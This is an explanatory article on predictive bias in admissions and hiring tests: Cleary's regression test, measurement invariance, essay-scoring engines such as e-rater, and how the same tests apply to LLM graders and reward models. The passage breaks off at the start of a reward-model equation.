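The average slope difference between Black and white students was close to zero for the SAT sections, but not for high school grades. An extra point of high school average was associated with 0.46 more grade points in college for white students, but only 0.32 more for Black students. The gap in first-year grades was therefore about 0.26 for students half a point above the mean high school average and 0.12 for those half a point below it. So the SAT looks better on slopes than high school grades, which many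 colleges would use in its place.

### The argument over Hispanic job applicants

Researchers had less evidence about Hispanic workers, and here they disagreed even about the direction of the error. They mostly calculated it from three numbers instead of fitting regression lines. One is the gap between the groups' average test scores, another is the gap between their average job performance, and the third is the correlation between scores and performance. With both gaps in standard deviations, and the same slope in each group,

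overprediction = performance gap − correlation × score gap

Whether a test overpredicts or underpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance can depend on a correction for range restriction. Suppose the score gap between two groups is 0.8 and the correlation between scores and performance is 0.25. The test then predicts a performance gap of 0.20. If the real gap is 0.30, employers will overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.10. If the correction raises the correlation to 0.50 but leaves the score gap and the real performance gap unchanged, the predicted gap becomes 0.40, and employers will underpredict that group's performance by 0.10.

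Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, had used this approach for Black workers because it avoids the intercept test that Aguinis and colleagues had criticized. After correcting their estimates for artifacts, they still found overprediction in most conditions, whether or not the slopes differed. This is good evidence that the flaw in the intercept test does not explain the overprediction for Black workers.

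For Hispanic workers, the approach first gave the opposite result. *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants* (Berry, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) updated the estimate of the performance gap, corrected it for range restriction, and combined it with published estimates of the other two numbers. Cognitive ability tests underpredicted Hispanic applicants' performance in most of the conditions modeled, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that employers could no longer defend these tests by saying they lacked predictive bias.

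Two years later, Berry and other colleagues reached a different answer in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2021). They objected that the three numbers had come from different sets of studies, with different jobs and workers. They found 119 studies that provided all three, and these showed overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. They also objected that the earlier paper had calculated its correlation from all groups combined, which mixes differences between groups with differences within them.

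Much of the remaining dispute is about range restriction. Sackett and his coauthors did not correct the score gap for it. About 83% of their studies had tested people already in the job, and they saw no sign that selection had narrowed the gap among these workers. Aguinis and Culpepper report that another team replied in 2023 that current employees had also been selected when they were hired, so some restriction is very likely. Sackett's team answered that the older studies rarely describe their applicants, so researchers lack the information they need to make a correction.

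Taking all three numbers from the same studies is an improvement, and it makes overprediction the better-supported answer. But the lower end of the range is close to zero, and the data needed to determine the right correction may no longer exist.

### Better fit and practical importance

Sackett also worked on the college data. He co-advised Dahlke's 2019 dissertation, *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, which presented four studies intended to refute the 2010 and 2016 papers. Dahlke and Sackett (2021), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, made two changes to the usual analysis.

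They combined the predictors into a composite score, because a college that lets high test scores make up for low grades selects on the combination. Slope differences on separate predictors can partly cancel in the composite. They also used a standardized effect size, which averages the gap between the two groups' lines over the scores people actually have and expresses it in standard deviations of the criterion. Unlike the statistic in a significance test, an effect size doesn't grow just because the sample is larger. They concluded that the old pattern for racial and ethnic groups does generalize across colleges. The College Board funded the work, and Sackett had consulted for it, but the critics' own reanalysis gives the same direction on average.

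Aguinis and Culpepper replied in 2023 with the same composite and a different measure. They compared three models for each cohort: one line for everybody, two lines that differ only in height, and two lines that differ in height and slope. The most flexible model can always match the data used to fit it at least as well as the others, so what counts is how well each one predicts data it was not fitted to. They estimated this with the Akaike information criterion,

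AIC = −2LL + 2k

where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed grades, and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. A lower AIC is better, so adding a slope difference helps only if it reduces −2LL by more than 2. The model with both differences had the lowest AIC in all 247 Black-white cohorts and all 264 Latino-white cohorts.

That result is surprisingly uniform. The average cohort had about 120 Black students, so noise should favor a simpler model at least occasionally, even if every slope really differed a little. In the 2016 analysis of the same data, no predictor had a significant slope difference in more than 40% of the Black-white cohorts. AIC is more lenient than a significance test, and a composite may reveal differences that single predictors do not, but neither seems enough to explain getting the same result in every cohort.

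Some older evidence points the other way. In *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, a report for the company behind the ACT, Sawyer tested equations on data he had not used to fit them. Equations that allowed for race or ethnicity were less accurate than a single equation for all students more often than they were more accurate. Prediction bias was usually much smaller than the ordinary error in predicting individual grades, and changes over time in a college's average grades caused much more of that bias than group differences did.

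Even if the flexible model does fit best everywhere, the differences could still be small, because in a large enough sample even a trivial slope difference would improve the fit. A large difference can also leave the fit almost unchanged. In one of Aguinis and Culpepper's simulations, the slope was 0.50 for one group and about 0.78 for the other. With 5,000 people, the AIC per person was 2.848 for a single line and 2.839 for the correct model. The gap was this small because only a tenth of the simulated people belonged to the second group.

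The same problem affects Mattern and Patterson's percentages of variance. Black students made up about 9% of the Black-white sample. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, a gap of 0.19 grade points accounts for at most 0.6% of the variance. If half the students were Black, the same gap could account for 1.8%, although nothing would have changed for any individual. An auditor who measures how much a model improves overall when it accounts for membership in a small group will nearly always find very little improvement.

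The gap itself, 0.19 grade points, is more informative, and it isn't trivial. By the 2016 estimates, the equation predicts about the same difference in grades between students who score 85 points apart on each of three SAT sections, each scored from 200 to 800. The equation's typical error for an individual student is larger, roughly 0.6 grade points if the standard deviation is again 0.7, but individual errors tend to average out over a group and a gap between the lines does not.

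The two sides also disagree about whether the direction of the error matters. Dahlke and Sackett wrote that researchers generally don't see small overprediction of minority performance as a problem, since it favors minority applicants. Aguinis and Culpepper answer that errors in either direction are objectionable under the professional standards, and that it is "no consolation" to a rejected applicant whose performance the test underpredicted that the lines are close together. In these data, that argument applies most clearly to women. Both sides accept that women's grades were 0.15 points higher than those of men with the same scores. Cleary thought this kind of error, underprediction, most deserved the word "unfair."

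### Evidence on current admissions tests

Camara and colleagues, who work for testing organizations, report that SAT scores correlate with first-year grades at 0.57 after correction for range restriction, and that adding high school grades raises the correlation to 0.66. They also describe a 2020 review by a University of California faculty task force, which found that test scores predicted success well for all major groups, and better for underrepresented minorities, first-generation students and low-income students than for others. That finding is mainly evidence about differential validity, not differential prediction.

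Most of the research they review covers older versions of the tests. The SAT became fully digital in March 2024, and the ACT and the main tests for graduate and business schools have become shorter since 2023, often with less reliable section scores. By the algebra above, lower reliability flattens the observed slopes and widens the spurious intercept difference between groups with different averages.

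Most US colleges no longer require test scores, although Harvard, Yale, MIT and several others require them again. The share of applicants who withheld their scores rose from 23% in 2019–20 to 53% in 2023–24. Applicants are more likely to withhold low scores than high ones, and their decision may also depend on the rest of their application. Studies that use only submitted scores will therefore have more severe range restriction than Mattern and Patterson did, and the standard correction may not remove it.

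## Can a test measure fairly and still predict unequally?

Cleary's definition of bias concerns how a test score predicts a later outcome, while measurement invariance concerns how a person's true ability translates into the score. In the 1990s Roger Millsap, a researcher in psychological measurement, proved that when groups differ in average ability, a test with random error generally can't be both unbiased in Cleary's sense and measurement invariant. Many psychologists had thought the two properties were more or less the same.

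### Measurement invariance

Write X for the score, T for a person's true standing on whatever the test measures, and G for the group. The test has measurement invariance if

P(X | T, G) = P(X | T)

This means that someone who already knew T would learn nothing more about the score from knowing G. The groups can still have different average scores, as they can under Cleary's definition.

Nobody observes T directly, so researchers infer it from several measurements that should all depend on it, such as the sections of a test. The usual method, factor analysis, treats the score on each section *j* as

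Xj = τj + λjT + error

The loading, λj, is how much the section score rises for each unit of T. The intercept, τj, is the expected score of someone whose T is 0. Researchers fit this model to both groups and add requirements one at a time.

Weak invariance requires only equal loadings. Suppose several word problems about subway timetables lower rural students' math scores by two points at every level of ability. The loadings are equal, but rural students score lower than city students who are just as good at math. Strong (or scalar) invariance rules this out by also requiring equal intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, reported a widespread belief that equal loadings were enough, and reanalyzed a study of minority IQ scores to show how researchers who check only the loadings can overlook bias.

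Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. If these differ, equally able people have the same expected score but not the same chance of admission. For example, suppose two applicants have a true standing of 65 and a college requires a score of 70. If random error has a standard deviation of 4 points for one and 8 for the other, their chances of getting in are 11% and 27%.

These comparisons require researchers to assume that at least one section, the anchor, works the same way in both groups. Without that assumption, they couldn't rule out bias, because a test that lowered rural students' scores by two points on every section would produce the same data as a real difference in ability.

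### Checking single questions

Test developers run a similar check on individual questions. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Developers can't detect this by comparing the groups' overall success rates on the question, because one group may be better prepared, so they first match people on ability, usually by total test score.

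Suppose 100 city students and 100 rural students have total scores between 60 and 64, and 80 of the city students but only 50 of the rural students get a certain question right. The odds of a correct answer are 80 to 20, or 4, for the city students and 50 to 50, or 1, for the rural students, so the odds ratio is 4. The commonly used Mantel-Haenszel procedure computes this ratio in every score band and combines the results into one. A ratio near 1 suggests that the question has no DIF.

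A combined ratio can miss a question that favors one group among weak students and the other among strong ones, but logistic regression can detect it. The equation has the same form as the one for differential prediction, but its outcome is the log-odds of a correct answer and its predictor is the total score. A nonzero b3 means one group's advantage changes with ability.

Matching on total scores has a weakness that statistics alone can't fix. If most of the questions put rural students at the same disadvantage, their total scores will be too low. The developer will then match them with weaker city students and find little DIF. A subtler problem is that if the groups differ in average ability, students with the same total score are not, on average, equally able. This also explains Millsap's result.

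### Why the two properties conflict

Suppose the made-up college has a strictly invariant test. Each score is a student's true preparation, on the same 100-point scale, plus random error. City students have an average preparation of 70 and rural students 60. In both groups, preparation has a variance of 80 and the error has a variance of 20, so the reliability is 0.8. Grades depend on preparation in the same way for everyone:

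grade = 1.0 + 0.02 × preparation + other influences

As the previous section explained, random error in the scores then puts the lower-scoring group's line below the other. With a reliability of 0.8, the best estimate of a student's preparation is four-fifths of the way from the group's average to the score. For students who score 65, that is 66 if they are from the city and 64 if they are rural, so their expected grades are 2.32 and 2.28. The same gap appears at every score:

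city: grade = 1.28 + 0.016 × score

rural: grade = 1.24 + 0.016 × score

This example assumes that the test measures fairly. But a single regression line for all students would overpredict rural students' grades, so by Cleary's definition the test is biased in their favor.

The college could make the lines identical by making the test worse. If it took 2.5 points off every rural student's score, both groups would follow the city line and the test would pass Cleary's check, but every rural student would score 2.5 points lower than an equally prepared city student with the same luck. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) describes a version of this, credited to Millsap, in which a developer equalizes the lines by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. *The Absence of Underprediction Does Not Imply the Absence of Measurement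 Bias* (Wicherts and Millsap, 2009) states the practical warning in its title.

In the example, the gap between the lines is

0.02 × difference in average preparation × (1 − reliability)

or 0.02 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.04. It disappears if the groups have the same average preparation or if the test has no random error. Equal slopes require something more. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, a thesis that Millsap supervised, summarizes his theorems. If a strictly invariant model describes both the test and the criterion, the slopes match only when true ability varies equally in both groups. A group with less variation has lower reliability, and so a flatter line.

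Both properties can therefore hold if the groups have the same average and spread of true ability, or if the test measures that ability perfectly. They can also hold by coincidence. If free tutoring raised rural students' grades by exactly 0.04, the lines would meet even though the test and the groups' preparation had not changed.

The conflict is often small in practice. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) calculated the difference in expected true standing between people from different groups with the same score, like the 66 and 64 above. If two groups are half a standard deviation apart and the reliability is 0.9 in both, the difference is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.05 standard deviations. Sočan also analyzed a psychological resilience questionnaire completed by Slovenian adults. The difference between those with more and less education exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only at scores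 of 12 or lower out of 40. So the claim in guidelines for European test reviewers that raw scores have the same meaning across groups once strong invariance holds is wrong in principle, but with a reliable test the error may not matter much.

### Running the regression backward

The apparent direction of bias can depend on which variable the researcher predicts. Suppose grades at the college have a standard deviation of 0.4, and among students who earned a 2.3, city students averaged 69 on the test and rural students averaged 61. From this comparison, the test seems biased against rural students, although the college overpredicts their grades if it uses the city line.

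Borsboom and colleagues consider this a reason to define bias by measurement invariance, since a measurement model specifies that ability affects scores and not the reverse. They add that if researchers judge bias by prediction, their verdict depends on which outcome they choose and when they record it. Those researchers would also have to call an intelligence test unbiased when equally intelligent people from different ethnic groups have different expected scores.

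Even so, an admissions officer has only the scores, and predictions from the city line will be 0.04 too high for rural students whatever the cause. The officer therefore has good reason to know about the gap, even though it doesn't show that the test is at fault.

Researchers can also compare the two regressions to check whether an invariant model could explain a gap. If it does, the group with higher average ability must have the higher line in both directions, as city students do here. Olivera Aguilar describes four data sets in which Millsap tested the model. The model fit one, with 12,424 people, and failed in the other three. In the largest, with 68,766 people, the group with the higher line in one direction had the lower line in the other.

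This check is weak when the data contain only one score and one outcome. Olivera Aguilar simulated a biased test and fitted the invariant model to the results. The standard test of fit rejected the model in about 5% of samples, no more often than it would reject a true model, even with 20,000 people per sample. The model fitted the biased data by overstating the difference in ability. The only sign of a problem was an impossible negative estimate of error variance, which appeared in every sample of that size. Adding a second predictor made the bias easier to detect.

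### Equal measurement and unequal error rates

An invariant test can also lead to more mistakes about one group than another. Borsboom and colleagues considered an institution that admits everyone above a cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants it admits, and specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants it rejects. These are the rates in Cole's rule and its mirror image, except that suitability is defined by true ability instead of later success.

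In their simplest example, every applicant is suitable, with a true ability either 1 or 2 points above the cutoff. The test's random error has a standard deviation of 1, so applicants 1 point above the cutoff have a 16% chance of scoring below it, and those 2 points above have a 2% chance, whichever group they come from. But 80% of the lower-scoring group are only 1 point above the cutoff, compared with 20% of the higher-scoring group. The institution therefore wrongly rejects 13% of the lower-scoring group and 5% of the higher-scoring group.

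They proved a general version for an invariant test with random error and two groups whose abilities follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages. The group with the higher average always has higher sensitivity and a larger share of suitable people among those admitted. The group with the lower average has higher specificity and a larger share of unsuitable people among those rejected. In simulations with group averages one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of admitted people who were suitable differed by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. More accurate measurement near the cutoff would reduce these differences.

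Borsboom and colleagues also covered groups with different spreads, but they got part of that result backward. Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected it in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*; Romeijn had also coauthored the original paper. Suppose two groups have an average ability of 60, the cutoff for suitability is 50, and the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 5 in the other. The more varied group has the higher specificity, not the less varied group as the 2008 result implied. The few unsuitable people in the less varied group are mostly just below 50, where an institution can easily admit them by mistake, while those in the more varied group tend to be further below.

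The correction also shows that the direction of these inequalities depends on how far each group's average is from the cutoff, measured in that group's standard deviations. Setting the cutoff to zero had concealed this in the original paper. The main conclusion survived, and Heesen and Romeijn extended the conflict beyond normal distributions and psychological tests, to any selection procedure in which a person's chance of acceptance rises with ability and doesn't otherwise depend on group.

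### Both checks on the same SAT data

Millsap complained in 2007 that researchers hardly ever checked both measurement and prediction on the same data, although nothing prevented it. *Evaluating Empirical Relationships Among Prediction, Measurement, and Scaling Invariance* (Moses, 2011) checked both for 12 pairs of tests. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) did so on a much larger scale with the College Board's data. Millsap, who had died in 2014, was a coauthor of the 2019 paper.

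They analyzed the same 247 Black-white and 264 Hispanic-white cohorts, from 176 colleges. They modeled the three SAT sections (critical reading, math and writing) as measures of a single common factor, then used that factor and high school grades to predict first-year college grades. They used critical reading as the anchor, assumed that loadings were equal across groups, and tested whether the intercepts for math and writing differed.

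The College Board had not released all the figures the usual method needs, so the study used two-stage least squares. This method first predicts an error-prone score from the other measures and then uses the predicted values in the regression, which removes much of the effect of random error.

At the 1% significance level, invariance of the math section was rejected in 74.5% of the Black-white cohorts and 29.9% of the Hispanic-white cohorts. It wasn't rejected for the writing section in any cohort. Black students scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations lower in math than white students with the same standing on the common factor, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower.

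These differences are large, but they don't establish that the math questions were biased. If Black students' schools had left them further behind in math than in reading, a model with one common factor and reading as its anchor would produce the same result. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the finding could be an artifact of this kind. They also mention unequal opportunities to learn the material and stereotype threat, the hypothesis that people perform worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group.

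They suggest that the math result may partly explain why the regression lines for college grades differ. Among the Black-white cohorts, 66% of those with a significant math difference also had significantly different regression intercepts, compared with 34% of the rest. But larger cohorts make both kinds of difference easier to detect, which could produce this association by itself. Also, if the math section understated Black students' ability, those with a given score should earn higher grades than predicted, just as taking 2.5 points off rural students' scores raised their line. In the College Board's data, they earn lower grades than predicted, so removing such a bias would probably make the overprediction larger.

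In the 2019 analysis mentioned in the previous section, nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences lost significance once the researchers allowed for measurement error. The number fell from 153 to 114 in the Black-white cohorts and from 109 to 85 in the Hispanic-white cohorts. The average gaps in grades hardly changed, going from 0.19 to 0.17 points for Black students and from 0.10 to 0.09 for Hispanic students. Many of the differences probably lost significance because two-stage least squares usually gives less precise estimates than ordinary regression. Random error in SAT scores seems to explain only a small part of the overprediction.

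### What an auditor can claim

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that research on machine learning fairness treats the model as the measuring instrument and people as its subjects, whereas in AI evaluation the models are the subjects. When an auditor checks a reward model for bias between groups of texts, the model is again the instrument, but its subjects are responses. The reward corresponds to the test score, and the quality of the response to the test taker's ability.

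Suppose an auditor finds that people choose answers in African American English less often than the rewards predict. The reward model may favor the dialect, but a noisy model that treated both dialects alike would produce the same gap if the answers in that dialect happened to be worse on average in the auditor's sample. If the auditor found no gap in such a sample, and people were choosing on quality alone, the model would have to be lowering the rewards for answers in that dialect by just enough to cancel the effect of the noise.

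To claim measurement invariance, an auditor therefore needs evidence about quality that doesn't come from the reward. Most reward models return a single number, so the auditor can't use factor analysis without adding other measures, such as expert ratings, and at least one of those has to be free of the same bias. Alternatively, the auditor can hold the content fixed and change only the dialect, as several experiments described later do.

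Claims about groups of raters are usually about prediction, which an auditor can test with only rewards and choices. If an auditor reports only that a reward model is "unbiased" toward speakers of a dialect, this could mean that the model predicts their choices as accurately as other people's, or that it doesn't penalize the way they write. A developer would need different data to check each claim.

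## What happened when machines learned to copy human essay graders?

Testing companies faced an early version of the reward model problem when they trained computers to grade essays. Like a reward model, an automated essay grader learns to reproduce human judgments of texts. For more than two decades, testing researchers have compared machine and human scores across groups, nearly always groups of writers. Their findings are therefore about text groups, not rater groups.

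### How ETS built and checked its grader

The best-documented grader is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's studies of how e-rater performed on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. ETS gives e-rater thousands of essays that trained raters have scored. E-rater measures features of each essay, such as language errors, word length, sophistication of vocabulary, and the number and length of the parts of the argument. A regression then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the human scores. ETS also filters out essays that look repetitive, irrelevant, or unusually short or long. On one type of GRE question, these filters caught 96% of the responses that raters had scored 0.

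The usual rules for accepting such a grader come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who published *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* in 2012. They asked for evidence that machine scores agree with human scores, relate sensibly to independent measures, and have acceptable consequences for subgroups. Testing companies mostly remember the numbers:

- The correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, so that the machine accounts for about half the variance. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones, can replace the correlation.
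- Machine and human should agree almost as well as two humans do, with a drop of less than 0.10.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.
- Within any subgroup, a difference of more than 0.10 standard deviations calls for further investigation.

### Where e-rater and the raters disagreed

In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. They sampled about 3,000 GRE essays that discussed an issue and another 3,000 that analyzed an argument. In every US gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores on the issue essays correlated more highly with a human rater's scores than a second human rater's did.

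Most groups also had nearly the same average score from e-rater as from human raters. The large exception was test takers from mainland China, whose issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from humans on a six-point scale. The gap was smaller and in the other direction for African American test takers, whose argument essays averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from humans. In a related ETS evaluation, the standardized differences were as large as 0.60 for China and 0.18 for African Americans, although the average difference over all test takers was 0.01 or 0.02.

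Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching caused the gap. Schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text, which raters marked down but e-rater could not detect. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where memorized text is harder to fit in, and it nearly vanished in Taiwan, where people speak the same language. Their results for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, are harder to explain by coaching. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, e-rater also inflated the scores of test takers from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

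ETS researchers later examined GRE essays from 2009 and 2010 and asked experts to rescore about 400 on which e-rater and human raters disagreed especially widely. Issue essays from China were longer than average and had more sophisticated vocabulary, but also more language errors. The experts' reviews suggested that e-rater was too lenient about errors, gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content. The human raters also seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*).

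Suppose raters never give more than a 3 to an essay full of errors, however long it is. A machine that scores essays with a weighted sum has no such limit, so it might add a point for length, take one off for errors, and give the essay a 4. If one group writes many long essays with errors, the machine will score that group's essays too high, even if it has no information about who belongs to the group. A reward model that gives too much credit for length could favor some writers in the same way.

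ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check. One person scores the essay, and if e-rater is within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS expected 41% to 47% of essays to still need a second reader. An earlier study tested how well different procedures predicted a person's score on another occasion. Averaging e-rater with one human came within half a point 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the check procedure and 76.6% for two humans. If ETS had considered only overall accuracy, it would have averaged e-rater's score with the human score, and about half of e-rater's error for Chinese test takers would have passed into their results.

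### What the 0.10 rule catches and misses

The subgroup rule catches a consistent upward or downward shift, like the one for China. It can miss errors that change direction, because they can cancel out in the average, as they did for the rural students. It also can't detect a bias that the machine shares with its raters. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a set of US student essays in which Black students received lower average scores than Asian students, even though the raters had anti-bias training. Unequal schooling or rater bias could explain the difference, and comparing the machine's scores with the raters' would not show which did.

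Chance can trigger the rule in small groups. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.75, a group of 100 essays will show a difference of more than 0.10 about one time in six, even when the machine has no bias.

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) found a less obvious kind of false alarm. The researchers simulated four scoring systems using recordings from a test of spoken English, with equal numbers of speakers of six languages. One system assigned random scores. Two added random noise to the human score, one a little and the other a lot, regardless of the speaker's language. The last ignored the recording and predicted the score from the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test.

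They then measured fairness in three ways, where *S* is the system's score and *H* the human score:

- *Overall score accuracy* is the share of the variance in the squared error, (*S* − *H*)², that the speaker's language explains.
- *Overall score difference* is the share of the variance in the signed error, *S* − *H*, that language explains.
- *Conditional score difference* is the extra share of the variance in *S* − *H* that language explains once the human score is in the equation.

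Zero is best on all three, so "accuracy" here really means inequality of accuracy.

| Simulated system | Correlation with human score | Standardized difference, German; Japanese | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.78; +0.63 | 0.020 | 0.189 | Not significant |
| Human score, little noise | 0.97 | −0.02; +0.02 | Not significant | 0.012 | Not significant |
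| Human score, more noise | 0.83 | −0.13; +0.11 | 0.003 | 0.058 | Not significant |
| Countries only | 0.44 | +0.93; −0.70 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |

The third system breaks the 0.10 rule for German and Japanese speakers although it has no information about language. A noisy predictor pulls scores toward the overall average, so it lowers a strong group's scores and raises a weak group's. German speakers averaged 3.35 on the four-point scale and Japanese speakers 2.29. When Loukina and colleagues resampled the data so that every group had the same distribution of human scores, the standardized differences fell below 0.02.

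The unfair system, which uses only countries, does best on overall score difference. It predicts each country's average correctly, so its errors cancel within each group. The conditional measure detects the unfairness, because two speakers with the same human score get different machine scores if they come from different countries. But the random system, whose scores are useless, passes that measure. An auditor needs at least two of these measures and a check that the scores are accurate.

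The conditional measure is a version of separation, with the human score as the outcome. Loukina and colleagues could treat human scores as the truth in their simulation, but real ratings contain error. As with the city and rural students, people from different groups with the same noisy score can differ in true standing. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) applies psychometric theory and simulations to this problem. Psychometricians want to compare essays from different groups that have the same true score.

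### Accuracy against the true score

An essay's true score, *T*, is the average rating it would get from a great many raters. Nobody observes it, but researchers can estimate how closely a machine's scores follow it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe the statistic, known as PRMSE. With *M* for the machine's score and *H* for one human rating,

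PRMSE = 1 − (mean of (*M* − *H*)² − rater error variance) / variance of *T*

Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.0 and two raters' scores correlate at 0.6. The true scores then have a variance of 0.6, and the other 0.4 is rater error. If the machine's mean squared difference from a single rater is 0.55, then 0.40 of that is the rater's error and 0.15 is the machine's. The PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75, so the machine removes three-quarters of the squared error from giving every essay the average score.

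A second group's essays might be harder to judge, with a rater error variance of 0.6. The same machine would then differ from a single rater by 0.75 instead of 0.55, but its PRMSE would still be 0.75. An auditor who looked only at the difference from a single rater might conclude that the machine serves this group worse. If the machine also scored the second group 0.3 points too low on average, its own error would rise by 0.3², or 0.09, and the PRMSE would fall to 0.60.

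Like a correlation, PRMSE can be lower for one group simply because that group's true scores vary less. If a group's true scores had a variance of only 0.3, the original machine error of 0.15 would give a PRMSE of 0.5, even though no essay was scored less accurately. Reporting the error alongside the PRMSE avoids this confusion.

To estimate rater error, researchers need two independent ratings for only some of the essays. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, 568 of 11,532 test takers had two ratings. When they wrote, there was no widely accepted cutoff for PRMSE, and the familiar rules can't replace one. They had seen a test question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in average scores, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

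### Language models as graders

Large language models can grade essays from written instructions, or after training on a few hundred examples. They don't necessarily share e-rater's biases. E-rater had scored test takers from several Asian countries higher than human raters did, but according to The Hechinger Report, ETS researchers found that ChatGPT scored Asian American students lower than human raters did.

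*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) has the largest comparison by first language. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on 480 essays and then had it score 12,100 TOEFL essays on new topics, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give each essay's human score only as a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the right band 78% of the time.

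The model agreed with human raters at similar rates overall, on 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers', but the rates differed widely within score bands. Among essays that raters had placed in the medium band, the model agreed on 64% of the German speakers' essays and 92% of the Japanese speakers'. In the high band, it agreed on 86% of the German speakers' essays and 52% of the Japanese speakers'. The model tended to score German speakers' essays higher than the raters did and Japanese speakers' essays lower, so its errors for the two groups fell in different bands but were about equally frequent overall.

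Within each band, essays by speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Gayed found no sign that the mix of languages in the training essays caused this gap. He suggests that the model may respond to features of writing that shouldn't count, or that the European speakers' essays may really be better than others in the same band, but his data can't show which explanation is right.

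His figures give the second explanation some support. Across the 11 languages, groups with a larger share of essays in the high band also tended to get higher scores from the model relative to the average for their band (a correlation of about 0.94). Hindi speakers, who are not European but often scored high, were among the furthest above that average, while Italian speakers were close to it. But the gap looks too big for this to explain all of it. If each group's exact scores followed a normal curve, European essays in the medium band would really be better by only about 0.1 points. Allowing for rater error, with a reliability of 0.8, would raise the expected gap to a little under 0.2, but the model's gap was 0.33. ETS's exact scores would settle the question.

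Liu, Qi and Lu reported in 2025 that a version of GPT-3.5 also overscored German speakers, by 0.29 standard deviations. Gayed takes this as a hint that the effect isn't limited to one model. But both studies used the same collection of essays, so coarse bands could have skewed both results.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader's bias depends on whether it can infer the writer's demographics. They had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by US students and, in separate sessions, guess each writer's gender and whether English was their first language. Gender had little effect on the scores. Among writers whose language background GPT-4o guessed correctly, that background explained 5.5% of the variance in signed scoring errors, and 9.3% after adjustment for the human score. Among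 the other writers, the effect of language background was not significant with or without that adjustment.

Those percentages are larger than they sound. Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to the smaller group, and if the weights made the two groups count equally, 5.5% of the variance corresponds to a gap of nearly half a standard deviation of the scoring errors. The results don't show that recognizing a writer as native or non-native causes the bias. GPT-4o probably identified the non-native writers whose essays sounded least native and the native writers who wrote fluently, so its correct guesses pick out the most different essays from the two groups. Its guesses were right 82% of the time on average, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been right more often.

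### Essays have a rubric

ETS trains its raters on a shared rubric, monitors them, and brings in another rater when two disagree too much. That makes it reasonable to treat their disagreement as error and their average rating as the target. People who choose between two chatbot answers usually have no rubric, and they may disagree because they want different things.

PRMSE would count those differences as noise. In the first section's 80/20 example, a reward model that matched the pooled preference on every such pair would have a perfect PRMSE, even though its rankings contradicted 90% of the smaller group's choices. To detect this, an auditor would have to estimate a separate true score for each rater group, using repeated judgments from within that group. Noise ceilings for preference data have the same problem.

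The comparison with essay grading is closest where people do share a standard, such as whether a medical answer is accurate. Even there, developers can't easily copy ETS's remedy of keeping a human reader for every GRE essay, because reinforcement learning produces far too many responses for people to read them all.

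## How can the slope and intercept test be run on a reward model or LLM judge?

An auditor can run the test by replacing the test score with the reward margin and the college grade with a person's choice. This takes response pairs that people in each group have judged, and the reward model's score for every response. With *m* for the margin, the simplest equation for group *g* is

log-odds that a person prefers *a* to *b* = βg × *m*

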